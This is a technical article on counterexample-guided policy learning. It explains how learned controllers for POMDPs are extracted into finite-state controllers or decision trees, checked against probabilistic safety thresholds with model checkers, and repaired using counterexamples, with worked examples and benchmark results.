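# Counterexample-guided policy learning: combining reinforcement learning and sampling with model checking

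## Background: learned policies, safety requirements and model checking

Counterexample-guided policy learning is a family of methods for building controllers for robots, vehicles and other systems that act under uncertainty, and for proving mathematically that each controller meets a stated safety requirement. The methods find good behaviour in large problems by learning from samples. This learning does not prove anything about the behaviour, so the methods combine it with model checking, which produces proofs by exhaustively analysing everything a system can do but is of little help in finding good behaviour. A learner proposes a controller, and a checker tests it against the safety requirement. If the controller fails, the checker returns evidence of the failure, called a counterexample, which the learner uses to correct its next proposal. This repeats until a controller passes or time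 runs out.

Learned controllers fail in ways that trial runs easily miss. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a learned controller influences which situations it meets next, so small errors can accumulate. A controller whose individual decisions all look robust may still end in a collision after a long run. The most mature verification tools in their survey examine one decision at a time. Counterexample-guided policy learning deals with whole runs, so it needs a model of the environment as well as the controller.

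### Models and policies

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, an initial state, and, for every state s and action a, the probability P(s, a, s′) that the next state is s′. This probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the controller observes the state, a table with one action per state may be enough, but in current reinforcement learning the policy is usually a neural network.

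Often the controller cannot observe the state directly. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a finite set of observations Z and a function O that maps each state to an observation, and several states may share the same one. The controller can use only its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far, so a policy for a POMDP maps histories to actions. The history also determines a belief, a probability distribution over the states the system might be in.

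*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot on a grid of four columns and three rows. The robot sees only the colour of its cell, and some cells are bad. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. One policy is to go right three times and then keep moving up and down between a blue cell and a gray one, where the robot can remain safe forever. The robot reaches these cells if all three moves right succeed, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Because it can't tell cells of the same colour apart, the robot has to count its moves to follow this policy.

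A finite-state controller (FSC) is a policy that does such counting with finitely many memory nodes. It consists of a set of nodes N, a starting node, a function γ that picks an action based on the current node and observation, and a function δ that picks the next node based on the same inputs. The grid policy needs four nodes. Running an FSC in a POMDP gives a system with probabilities but no choices, which is a Markov chain. This induced Markov chain has states (s, n), each pairing a state of the environment with a memory node, and it moves from (s, n) to (s′, δ(n, O(s))) with probability P(s, γ(n, O(s)), s′). It has at most |S| × |N| states, however long the runs are.

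### Safety requirements

Temporal logic is a compact notation for requirements on whole runs. The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". So □¬Bad holds for a run that never enters a bad state, and ¬Bad U Good holds for a run that reaches a good state and avoids all bad ones on the way. A robot that stands still in a harmless corner satisfies □¬Bad but not ¬Bad U Good. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, argue that reward functions, the scores that reinforcement learning normally maximises, are not expressive enough to define complex, temporally extended tasks this concisely.

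A stochastic model may have no policy that is safe on every run, so the safety requirement needs a probability threshold α. Threshold safety requires P(□¬Bad) > α, meaning that the system avoids bad states forever with probability greater than α. The grid policy meets this requirement for α = 0.7 but not for α = 0.75.

### What samples give and what a model checker gives

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, mostly in simulation. Policy-gradient algorithms run a policy with adjustable parameters, collect rewards, and shift the parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, limits how far one update may move the policy. Online planners choose each action at run time instead of computing a policy in advance. DESPOT, for example, searches a sparse tree of simulated futures from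 the current history, picks the action that looks best, and searches again after the next observation. Such planners cope with large POMDPs, but Chakraborty and colleagues note that they give no guarantee before deployment and that the search can cause delays at run time. An FSC avoids this search because it only looks up an action and a next node.

A probabilistic model checker such as Storm or PRISM takes a Markov chain and a temporal-logic requirement, and computes the probability that a run satisfies the requirement. It calculates this from the transition probabilities, without sampling any runs, and accounts for all possible runs, including infinitely long ones. For a requirement such as □¬Bad, it solves a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019) write in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*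 that such methods can handle billions of states.

In a small example of the computation, a robot in state Narrow stands before a narrow passage and has two actions, Fast and Slow. Fast leads to Goal with probability 0.9 and to Crash with probability 0.1. Slow leads to Goal with probability 0.6, leaves the robot in Narrow with probability 0.39, and leads to Crash with probability 0.01. Threshold safety with α = 0.98 requires the crash probability to stay below 0.02.

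The policy that picks Fast crashes with probability 0.1, so the checker refutes it, and the single path from Narrow to Crash is the evidence. For the policy that always picks Slow, let x be the probability of ever crashing from Narrow. The robot crashes at once with probability 0.01, or it remains in Narrow with probability 0.39 and faces the same x again:

x = 0.01 + 0.39x, so x = 0.01 / 0.61 ≈ 0.0164.

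That is below 0.02, so the checker has proved that Slow is safe. The single equation covers infinitely many runs, including those that crash on the first attempt, on the second (probability 0.0039), on the third (0.0015) and so on.

The robot's policy needs memory if it is to try Slow a fixed number of times and then switch to Fast. An FSC for this policy needs one node per attempt, and the induced chain has a copy of Narrow for each node.

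| Controller | Memory nodes | Crash probability | Limit 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0.1000 | refuted |
| Slow three times, then Fast | 4 | 0.0214 | refuted |
| Slow four times, then Fast | 5 | 0.0183 | proved |
| Always Slow | 1 | 0.0164 | proved |

It would be very hard to tell the second row from the third by testing, because the excess of 0.0214 over the limit amounts to two standard errors only after more than 40,000 runs. Even a plainly unsafe policy can pass a test of ordinary size. For example, a policy that crashes with probability 0.03 completes 100 runs without a crash with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.05. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives the general form: a hypothesis with an error rate above ε passes q independent random tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which more tests reduce but never bring to zero.

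### Hard to find, easy to check

Model checkers can compute a safe policy directly for an MDP, because finding one is tractable when the controller sees the state. With partial observation the problem becomes undecidable, so no algorithm can correctly determine, for every POMDP and every α, whether a policy exists that meets the threshold. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* attributes this to the combination of an unlimited time horizon and only probabilistic information about the state. The proof starts from probabilistic finite automata, which read a string of letters and change state at random with each letter. No algorithm can decide in general whether some string makes such an automaton accept with probability above a threshold. A controller whose observations all look the same poses a similar problem, since its policy is a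 string of actions chosen without feedback.

Even restricted versions of the problem are hard. Carr and colleagues report that finding a policy with the highest reward is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is finite and memory is limited, and no efficient algorithm is known for problems in that class. The problem is still NP-hard for policies with no memory, and it is EXPTIME-complete, which is harder again, for general temporal-logic requirements with limited memory. By contrast, checking a given FSC takes time polynomial in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller, because the induced chain has at most |S| × |N| states and can be analysed with linear algebra.

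This gap between finding and checking is the reason for the loop. Chakraborty and colleagues also show that it makes sense to search for an FSC, because if any policy achieves P(□¬Bad) > α, then some FSC does too. With probability 1, a run that stays safe forever reaches a belief from which a finite-memory policy can guarantee safety. A policy that exceeds the threshold therefore has more than α probability of reaching such a belief within some finite number of steps. An FSC can store that policy's choices for those steps and then switch to the finite-memory policy.

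A program could therefore list all FSCs, smallest first, and check them one by one. It would find a safe controller if one existed and run forever otherwise. But the list is usually too long to search this way. Each pair of a node and an observation needs an action and a next node, so there are (|A| × |N|)^(|N| × |Z|) ways to fill in the tables. With four actions, three colours and four nodes, as in the grid, that makes 16¹², or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, and a machine that checked a million controllers a second would need about nine years. Chakraborty and colleagues report that PAYNT, a tool that searches the space of controllers much more efficiently, still scales poorly as the required memory grows. A learner that has sampled the environment can instead start from a plausible controller.

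### The loop and its ancestors

In its general form the loop has five lines:

```
1  candidate ← learner proposes a policy
2  verdict, evidence ← checker tests candidate on the model
3  if verdict is "safe": return candidate
4  learner updates itself with evidence
5  go to line 1
```

The loop exits only at line 3, so anything it returns has passed the check, however crude the learner is. Whether it ever returns anything depends on the learner and how it uses the evidence. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) models loops of this kind as a learner that repeatedly queries an oracle, and analyses how their power changes with the kind of counterexample and the amount of memory the learner has. The ideas behind lines 1, 2 and 4 come from three older methods.

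L\*, introduced in Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987), is an algorithm for learning an unknown regular set, a set of words that some finite automaton can recognise. The learner uses two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a particular word belongs to the set, and an equivalence query tests whether the learner's current automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the equivalence query returns a counterexample, a word that the automaton misclassifies. The Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* work through the example of words over a and b in which the number of b's leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. The learner starts with a one-state automaton that rejects everything and receives the counterexample bbb. Its next automaton has two states but still rejects everything, so it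 receives the same counterexample. After more membership queries, the learner reaches the correct four-state automaton. Each counterexample reveals at least one missing state, so the learner never needs more equivalence queries than there are states in the smallest correct automaton. An FSC is also a finite automaton, one that outputs actions, so Chakraborty and colleagues can learn controllers in the same way, with a planner answering membership queries and a model checker replacing the equivalence query. Unlike the equivalence query in L\*, the model checker can accept a candidate that differs from the planner's policy, provided the candidate is safe.

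*Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), presents a method for checking models that are too large to check directly. The method merges many states into one abstract state and allows a move between two abstract states whenever some member of the first can move to some member of the second. The small model then has every behaviour of the large one and possibly more. A requirement on all runs that holds in the small model therefore holds in the large one, but a failure may be spurious, caused only by the merging. For example, take a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow, and merge green and yellow into "go". The abstract light can stay in "go" forever, which violates the requirement that red always comes round again, although the real light never does this. The method follows the abstract counterexample to the point where the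 real system can no longer match it, splits the abstract state there, and checks again. Finding the coarsest split that removes the error is NP-hard, so Clarke and colleagues settle for a good one. In a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, which two versions of the model checker SMV had failed to verify, the method exposed a subtle error after three rounds of refinement. The counterexample is used here to correct the abstract model of the system, an idea that comes up again wherever a policy acts in a continuous space.

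The third method behind counterexample-guided policy learning is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which writes programs. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) describes a system in which a programmer leaves holes in a program and supplies a slow but obviously correct version as the specification. The task is to find hole values c such that the completed program S agrees with the specification P on every input x, or in symbols ∃c ∀x: P(x) = S(x, c). The system uses two solvers for Boolean formulas. One finds a c that is right on a list of stored inputs, which starts with a single random input. The other searches for an input on which that c goes wrong, and each input it finds is added to the list. The list usually stays short. For one checksum routine with 32 input bits, and so more than four billion possible inputs, the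 solvers needed 25 rounds to settle 512 unknown bits. The name CEGIS appears in Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík's *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, which extends the algorithm to concurrent programs. Policy learning similarly collects failures and uses all of them to choose the next candidate. However, one crash does not rule out a policy under threshold safety the way one bad input rules out a program, because even the robot that always picks Slow crashes occasionally.

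## Turning a neural policy into a controller that can be checked

A model checker needs a candidate policy with finitely many memory nodes, but the learners that handle large POMDPs best produce neural networks. Policy extraction therefore builds a small controller that imitates the network, and the checker analyses this controller. The robot must then run the controller instead of the network, because the proof does not cover the network.

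### Why a recurrent network has no usable finite chain

The usual neural policy for a POMDP is a recurrent neural network (RNN). At each step it combines the current observation with a memory vector h of real numbers, and outputs action probabilities and a new vector. Pairing environment states with memory contents, as for an FSC, gives chain states (s, h), but h can take infinitely many values. Two histories that differ in one early observation usually leave slightly different vectors, even if the network acts the same way after both. Finite computer precision hardly helps, since a vector of 32 numbers with 32 bits each can take 2¹⁰²⁴ values. The checker would need an equation for every reachable pair, so in practice people estimate an RNN's performance by simulation.

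An early workaround was to design the memory by hand. Carr and colleagues, for example, let the controller move to its next node whenever an observation repeated, and took only the action probabilities from the network. Newer methods infer the memory from the network's behaviour. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents Lexpop, which offers two such methods. Lexpop trains an RNN with PPO in a fast simulator of the known POMDP, extracts an FSC, and passes it to Storm.

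Lexpop's controllers may choose both actions and memory nodes at random. If γ(a | n, z) is the probability of action a in node n after observation z, and δ(n′ | n, z) is the probability of moving to node n′, the induced Markov chain has the transition probabilities

P((s, n), (s′, n′)) = δ(n′ | n, O(s)) · Σₐ γ(a | n, O(s)) · P(s, a, s′).

Both extraction methods treat the RNN as a black box and learn from the same recordings of 256 parallel simulations, each 4,001 steps long. The recordings contain about a million observations, each paired with the network's action.

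### Merging histories with the same future

The first method is Alergia, an algorithm for learning probabilistic automata from samples. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, adapted it to systems that receive inputs and respond with random outputs, and tested it on models of slot machines. When Lexpop applies the algorithm to a policy, the inputs are observations and the outputs are actions. It works as follows:

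1. Arrange the recorded runs in a prefix tree. Runs that begin alike share a path from the root, and each branch carries the number of runs that took it.
2. Keep the root as the first memory node, and compare each node next to the kept ones with the nodes kept so far.
3. Treat two nodes as compatible if the policy chose actions with similar frequencies in both, for every observation, and if the same holds for all their matching successors further down the tree.
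4. If the nodes are compatible, redirect the branch to the kept node and add the counts of the two subtrees together. Otherwise keep the new node as a further memory node.
5. When no nodes remain, turn the counts into probabilities.

What counts as "similar" depends on a statistical test. Mao and colleagues use a Hoeffding bound, which in its usual form accepts two frequencies f₁/n₁ and f₂/n₂ as equal if

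|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/ε)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

Suppose that after one history the policy went right in 18 of 20 cases, and after another in 12 of 20. The frequencies differ by 0.3. With ε = 0.05 the bound is 0.61, so the algorithm merges the two histories unless their successors differ. With 200 cases each and the same frequencies, the bound falls to 0.19 and the algorithm keeps them separate. Hudák and colleagues replace this bound with a stricter χ² test. In the 20-case example the statistic is 4.8, above the 5% cutoff of 3.84, so the histories stay separate. The χ² test distinguishes memory nodes better but produces slightly larger controllers.

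Either test merges nodes unless there is evidence against it in the data, so histories that rarely occur in the recordings tend to be merged on little evidence. The resulting controller may therefore act differently from the network in unusual situations. The model checker takes these situations into account, however rare they were in the recordings, because it uses the controller's actual choices. If the RNN behaves exactly like some FSC, Alergia recovers that FSC in the limit of unlimited data. However, Alergia works poorly with large sets of observations and actions, and the user cannot easily control the size of the resulting FSC.

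### Forcing the memory into a chosen number of nodes

Lexpop's second method trains another network whose memory is finite by design. It builds on *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018), which trained small networks to compress an RNN's memory vectors and observation features into codes made of the values −1, 0 and +1. With these networks inserted, the RNN has only finitely many possible memory states. For the Atari game Pong, the procedure gave a perfect policy with 3 memory states and 10 distinct observations. However, the compression errors can add up. In one artificial task, compressing either the memory or the observations left performance perfect, but compressing both left it at 98%, even after further training.

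The number of codes also grows exponentially with their length, so eight units already allow 3⁸ = 6,561 memory states. Lexpop's self-interpretable Gumbel-softmax network (SIG) avoids this by using one unit per memory node. At each step it computes a vector p with one score per node, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next node. The finished controller simply draws a node from this distribution. During training this would be a problem, because a random draw gives no gradient, the information about how a small change in the scores would change the result. SIG therefore computes

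m = softmax((p + g) / τ),

where g is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and τ is a temperature. Picking the largest entry of p + g would be an exact draw from softmax(p), and the formula is a smooth approximation of that choice. If p + g is (2, 1, 0.5), a temperature of 1 gives the blurred memory (0.63, 0.23, 0.14), while a temperature of 0.1 puts more than 0.9999 on the first node. Training starts at a high temperature and lowers it, so the network gradually learns to work with a memory that is in one node at a time. Its objective is to predict the actions in the recordings.

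To extract the controller, Lexpop then takes every node n and observation z, sets the memory to n, feeds in z, and records the network's action probabilities as γ(· | n, z) and its next-node probabilities as δ(· | n, z). Finally, it removes nodes that the controller can never reach. SIG has no convergence guarantee like Alergia's, but the user sets the maximum number of nodes.

Training the finite network directly by reinforcement learning would make extraction unnecessary. Hudák and colleagues tried this with PPO and found that the discrete memory hampered exploration and made learning much slower. Similarly, Koul and colleagues could not train good finite-memory networks from scratch on Atari games. Unrestricted memory seems to make a good policy easier to find, even when a controller with only a few nodes can carry it out.

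### How good the extracted controllers are

Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a solver that combines a partial exploration of beliefs with a search for small FSCs. SAYNT had 30 minutes per model. Lexpop needed about 23 minutes for training and another 2 to 8 for extraction. SAYNT is deterministic, so it ran once. Lexpop ran with 10 random seeds, and the table gives interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs. The last three rows show probabilities of reaching a target and the other rows show expected rewards, with higher values better in both cases.

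| Model | States | SAYNT | RNN, simulated | Alergia controller (nodes) | SIG controller (3 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
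| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

On the five largest models, all ten runs beat SAYNT, whichever extraction method was used. SAYNT has to explore a huge number of beliefs on large models, where it mostly kept an initial policy that uses no memory. Among the small models, the two systems are about level on maze-10, and SAYNT clearly wins on rocks-16. The RNN itself reached only −48.17 in simulation there, and the SIG controller was just 0.53 worse, so extraction does not explain the loss.

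The loss from extraction is small in most rows, and usually smaller with SIG than with Alergia. The loss is larger when Lexpop trains one controller for a whole set of environments. Three nodes suffice, but Hudák and colleagues fixed this limit in advance and gave SIG large layers so that it could base most decisions on the current observation. The evade-n17 model has 158,000 observations, so even a three-node controller for it is a table with up to 474,000 entries.

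The number of nodes affects verification because it multiplies the size of the induced chain. For drone-2-8-1, the chain has up to 1.56 million states with three nodes and up to 2.6 million with five. Storm took up to six times as long to verify an Alergia controller as a SIG controller.

The RNN column contains estimates from simulated runs, while the controller columns contain averages of values that Storm calculated from the model. Someone who deployed the RNN on drone-2-8-1 because it scores 0.61 rather than 0.58 would give up the guarantee. That guarantee does not depend on how the training went. Lexpop trains with artificial bonus rewards and a discount factor of 0.995, under which a reward 200 steps away counts for 37% of its value, but Storm evaluates the controller on the original objective, without the bonuses or discounting.

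### Compressing a strategy that a solver has already computed

In *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*, Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) extract a controller from a strategy that Storm computes by exploring beliefs, rather than from a neural network. The strategy is a table that assigns an action to each explored belief, and it has thousands of rows for large problems. Where Storm stops exploring, the strategy uses a simple precomputed one instead. Bork and colleagues use L\* to compress the table into an FSC.

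Their version of L\* replaces membership queries with output queries, which look up the action for a sequence of observations. The answer can also be "don't care", if the sequence does not occur under the strategy, or "don't know", if Storm stopped exploring before that point. The equivalence query compares the proposed FSC with the table, so it tests only whether the FSC copies the strategy. A separate analysis of the induced Markov chain gives the FSC's value.

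In a small example, a robot lands at random in one of four cells and has to reach the bottom right one. The two left cells look blue, and the top right one looks yellow. The strategy's table has three rows: start the run, go right after seeing blue, and go down after seeing yellow. L\* at first keeps several nodes separate because some have an action where others have "don't care". A final step merges nodes that do not contradict each other, leaving one.

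The "don't know" entries leave room for improvement. One heuristic fills them with a random mix of the actions that the FSC already takes after the same observation. Another treats them as "don't care", which allows more merging. The results vary a great deal:

- On hallway2, the second heuristic reduced 4,517 belief states to 12 nodes and raised the expected reward slightly, from 0.05 to 0.06. The first needed 17 nodes but reached 0.16.
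- On grid-avoid-4-0, the first heuristic raised the probability of success from 0.80 to 0.93, and the second lowered it to 0.71.
- On rocks-16, the second heuristic produced a controller with infinite expected cost.

Because learning took less than a second on most benchmarks, Bork and colleagues recommend running all variants and keeping the best.

Two of the benchmarks also appear in the Lexpop experiments. On rocks-16, Bork and colleagues obtained a two-node controller in 34 seconds with an expected cost of 44, better than Lexpop's 48.70. On network-3-8-20, their method timed out after an hour, whereas Lexpop's controllers beat SAYNT. Compressing a solver's strategy is therefore a good option when the solver does well and its strategy has a simple structure, but a trained RNN is more useful on models the solver cannot handle.

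### Decision trees

When the controller can observe the full state, it may need no memory, and the obstacle to checking it is the network's complexity. A decision tree is easier to analyse. Each inner node compares one number, such as a position or a speed, with a threshold, and each leaf gives an action. The tree therefore divides the state space into boxes with one action each.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that distils a network into such a tree. Fitting a tree to recordings of the network alone works poorly, because the tree's first mistakes lead to states that the network never visited. VIPER therefore runs the current tree, labels the states it reaches with the network's actions, adds them to the data and fits a new tree. It also samples states in proportion to how much reward the worst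 action there would lose compared with following the network, so the tree becomes accurate where mistakes would lose the most reward and can be less accurate elsewhere.

The weighting makes the tree much smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score on Atari Pong, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues then calculated how far a given state could change before the tree chose a different action. This took under 3 seconds per state for the small tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the large one. For a neural network, the verifier Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

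A simplified Pong game shows why the network and the tree must be checked separately. The network played perfectly in 50 test games, and so did a 31-node tree that VIPER extracted from it. But the solver Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position, although Bastani and colleagues could not rule out that it failed from others. They repaired the tree by adding a node that chooses a safer action in that region, and Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

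*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that avoids distillation by training the decision tree itself with PPO. The tree makes hard yes-or-no decisions when it acts, and the training algorithm uses a smooth approximation only to calculate gradients. After pruning, the trees average just 50.5 nodes. The trained tree goes to the checker without being converted, so no information is lost between training and checking.

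Trees trained directly can still score lower than networks because they are less flexible. On the Pendulum task, a network scored −191, SYMPOL −323 and the better of two distilled trees −854. On LunarLander, the network scored 241 and SYMPOL only −57. Trees do better on grid worlds with discrete features, and in one of these SYMPOL beat the network by 0.953 to 0.760. Marton and colleagues have removed the gap between the trained policy and the checked one, but their trees still perform worse than the best available policy on physical control tasks.

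A tree can also score almost perfectly and still be unsafe. CartPole is a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. Bastani and colleagues proved a three-node tree safe on a version of it, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified physics. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 VIPER trees over 200 steps. Its verifier starts with the box of all initial states, cuts it along the tree's thresholds, moves each piece forward by one step and repeats. Larger trees cut the states into more pieces, so the verifier can run out of memory before the last step.

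The verifier could not prove any of the 21 trees safe for 200 steps, and simulation confirmed real failures in 20 of them. One tree with a nearly perfect score failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about one chance in 8,000 of revealing such a failure. König and colleagues then use the regions that lead to failure as starting points for retraining.

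## What a counterexample contains and how it is computed

In a system without probabilities, one path to a bad state refutes □¬Bad. Threshold safety allows occasional failures, so the checker has to show that the policy's total probability of failure exceeds the threshold, usually with a set of paths.

Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, define this kind of counterexample as a set of paths through a finite Markov chain, here the one induced by the candidate policy. Each path starts in the initial state and ends when it first reaches a bad state. No path is the beginning of another, so no run is counted twice and the path probabilities can be added. If the total exceeds λ, the set refutes the requirement that the failure probability be at most λ.

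The model checker's equations give a failure probability for each state, but not the paths that lead to failure. A separate algorithm has to search for the counterexample after the check fails, as Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014) explain in their survey *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*.

### Listing the most probable failures

The counterexample with the fewest paths consists of the most probable ones. Han and colleagues find them with algorithms for shortest paths:

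1. Connect all bad states to one new final state, so that every failure ends in the same place.
2. Give each transition with probability p the length −ln p. A certain transition has length 0, and improbable ones are long.
3. Find the shortest path from the initial state to the final state, then the second shortest, and so on.
4. Add up the probabilities of these paths and stop as soon as the sum exceeds λ.

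Logarithms turn products into sums, so a path with probability q has length −ln q, and the shortest path is the most probable one. Dijkstra's algorithm finds it in time O(m + n log n) for a chain with n states and m transitions. The number of paths a counterexample needs isn't known in advance, so step 3 needs an algorithm that can produce one more path on demand.

A robot that always picks Slow crashes with probability 0.0164, so it violates the crash limit if the limit is lowered from 0.02 to 0.015. The transition from Narrow to Crash has length 4.605, and each extra step in Narrow adds 0.942 to the path's length.

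| Path | Length | Probability | Sum so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash on the first attempt | 4.605 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Crash on the second attempt | 5.547 | 0.0039 | 0.0139 |
| Crash on the third attempt | 6.488 | 0.001521 | 0.015421 |

Three paths are therefore enough. They also refute every other controller that picks Slow on its first three attempts, whatever it does afterwards, because it has the same three paths. They do not prove that every controller breaks the limit, although every controller does in this example, since always picking Slow is the safest policy.

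The list can also show which decision needs changing. With the original limit of 0.02, the controller that picks Slow three times and then Fast fails narrowly. Its four crash paths have probabilities of 0.01, 0.0059, 0.0039 and 0.0015, and they exceed the limit only when all four are added together. The second most probable path is the only one that contains Fast. If the controller picks Slow on the fourth attempt as well, and Fast on the fifth, it passes.

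Real counterexamples can contain far more paths. Han and colleagues describe a three-state chain with a loop, in which each pass reaches the target with probability 0.01. It takes almost 700 paths for their combined probability to exceed 0.999. They also analyse a protocol in which processes draw random identifiers, and draw again if no process has an identifier to itself. With four processes and four identifiers, 216 of the 256 possible draws succeed, which gives 216 successful paths in the first round. The other 40 draws lead to a second round with 40 × 216 = 8,640 successful paths, and the third round has 345,600. A counterexample to the requirement "the protocol succeeds with probability at most 0.99" needs about 250,000 paths.

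### When the failure probability equals the limit

If the requirement is that the failure probability be *at most* λ, every policy that violates it has a finite counterexample. The policy's failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that end in failure. Since this sum exceeds λ, adding up finitely many of those paths' probabilities is enough to exceed λ.

Threshold safety, however, sets a strict limit, so a policy whose failure probability is exactly 1 − α also fails the requirement. Han and colleagues point out that a finite counterexample may not exist for such strict limits. The robot that always picks Slow crashes with probability 0.01/0.61, which is exactly 1/61. If the limit is also 1/61, the first n paths have a total probability of

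(1 − 0.39ⁿ) / 61,

which is less than 1/61 for every n. Only the infinite set of all crash paths reaches the limit. The problem does not arise if the failure probability comes from finitely many paths, as it does for the policy that picks Fast, which has only one crash path.

An exact match is unlikely when a designer chooses a round number for α. If one occurs, a program that lists paths until their total probability reaches the limit would never stop, so it needs either a cap on the number of paths or a finite way to describe infinitely many.

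### Regular expressions and critical subsystems

Long lists usually come from loops, and a regular expression can describe all the repetitions at once. For the Slow policy, the expression is "stay in Narrow any number of times, then crash". If one pass through a loop has probability v, allowing any number of passes contributes a factor of 1/(1 − v). The expression's value is then 0.01 × 1/(1 − 0.39) = 1/61, which also settles the boundary case. Han and colleagues build such expressions by removing states from the chain one at a time. The order of removal strongly affects the expression's length, and no efficient method can get close to the shortest one.

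A critical subsystem describes the failing paths by the part of the chain they run through. *Minimal Counterexamples for Linear-Time Probabilistic Verification* (Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues, 2014) keeps some of the states and the transitions between them, with their original probabilities, and deletes the rest. The subsystem is critical if the probability of reaching a bad state inside it still exceeds λ. Deleting states can only remove failing paths, so the full chain also violates the limit. A critical subsystem is never larger than the chain, and a minimal one has as few states as possible.

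Wimmer and colleagues use an example with seven states, of which s₃ is bad:

- s₁ leads to s₂ with probability 0.7 and to s₄ with probability 0.3.
- s₂ leads to s₃ with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays where it is.
- s₄ always leads to s₅, which leads to s₃ or s₆ with probability 0.5 each.
- s₆ leads back to s₄ or to the harmless s₇, again with probability 0.5 each.

The failure probability from s₁ is 0.9. If the limit is 0.6, the states s₁, s₂ and s₃ form a minimal critical subsystem with a failure probability of 0.7. The path method instead selects the two most probable paths, s₁s₂s₃ with probability 0.49 and s₁s₄s₅s₃ with probability 0.15, which together exceed the limit but include five states. Minimizing the number of paths is therefore a different goal from minimizing the number of states, and a counterexample with few states is usually more useful for deciding where the learner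 should make changes.

Wimmer and colleagues find a minimal critical subsystem by solving a mixed integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each state s has two variables. The variable x_s is 1 if the subsystem contains s and 0 otherwise, and p_s, which lies between 0 and 1, represents the probability of failure from s within the subsystem.

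```
minimise    Σ x_s − ½ · p_init
subject to  p_s = x_s                   for every bad state s
            p_s ≤ x_s                   for every other state s
            p_s ≤ Σ P(s, s′) · p_s′     for every other state s
            p_init > λ
```

The second condition sets p_s to 0 for every deleted state. The third limits p_s to the average of the next states' values, weighted by the transition probabilities, and the last makes the subsystem critical. Among subsystems of equal size, the term −½ · p_init selects the one with the highest failure probability. The factor ½ ensures that adding a state never lowers the objective, because an extra state adds 1 and the resulting increase in p_init subtracts at most ½. One first has to remove all states that cannot reach a bad state. Otherwise two harmless states that lead only to each other could both have p_s = 1 without violating any condition.

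This optimisation can require a lot of computation. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019) proved in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* that deciding whether a critical subsystem of a given size exists is NP-complete even for chains without loops. However, a user can stop the solver early and still get the best subsystem found so far and a lower bound on the minimal size.

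Heuristics are faster, but Wimmer and colleagues found that the subsystems these produce were sometimes up to a hundred times larger than necessary. Ábrahám and colleagues compare two heuristics on a chain with nine states and a limit of 0.4. One collects the states on the most probable failing paths until they form a critical subsystem, which takes six states. The other starts with the most probable failing path, then looks for the most probable detours that leave the collected states and return to them, and needs only four states.

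Someone who receives a critical subsystem still has to compute its failure probability, which is as hard as checking a model in general. Funke and colleagues therefore propose a certificate that is easier to check. It assigns a number z(s) ≥ 0 to every state s that is not bad, such that

z(s) ≤ P(s, Bad) + Σ P(s, s′) · z(s′),

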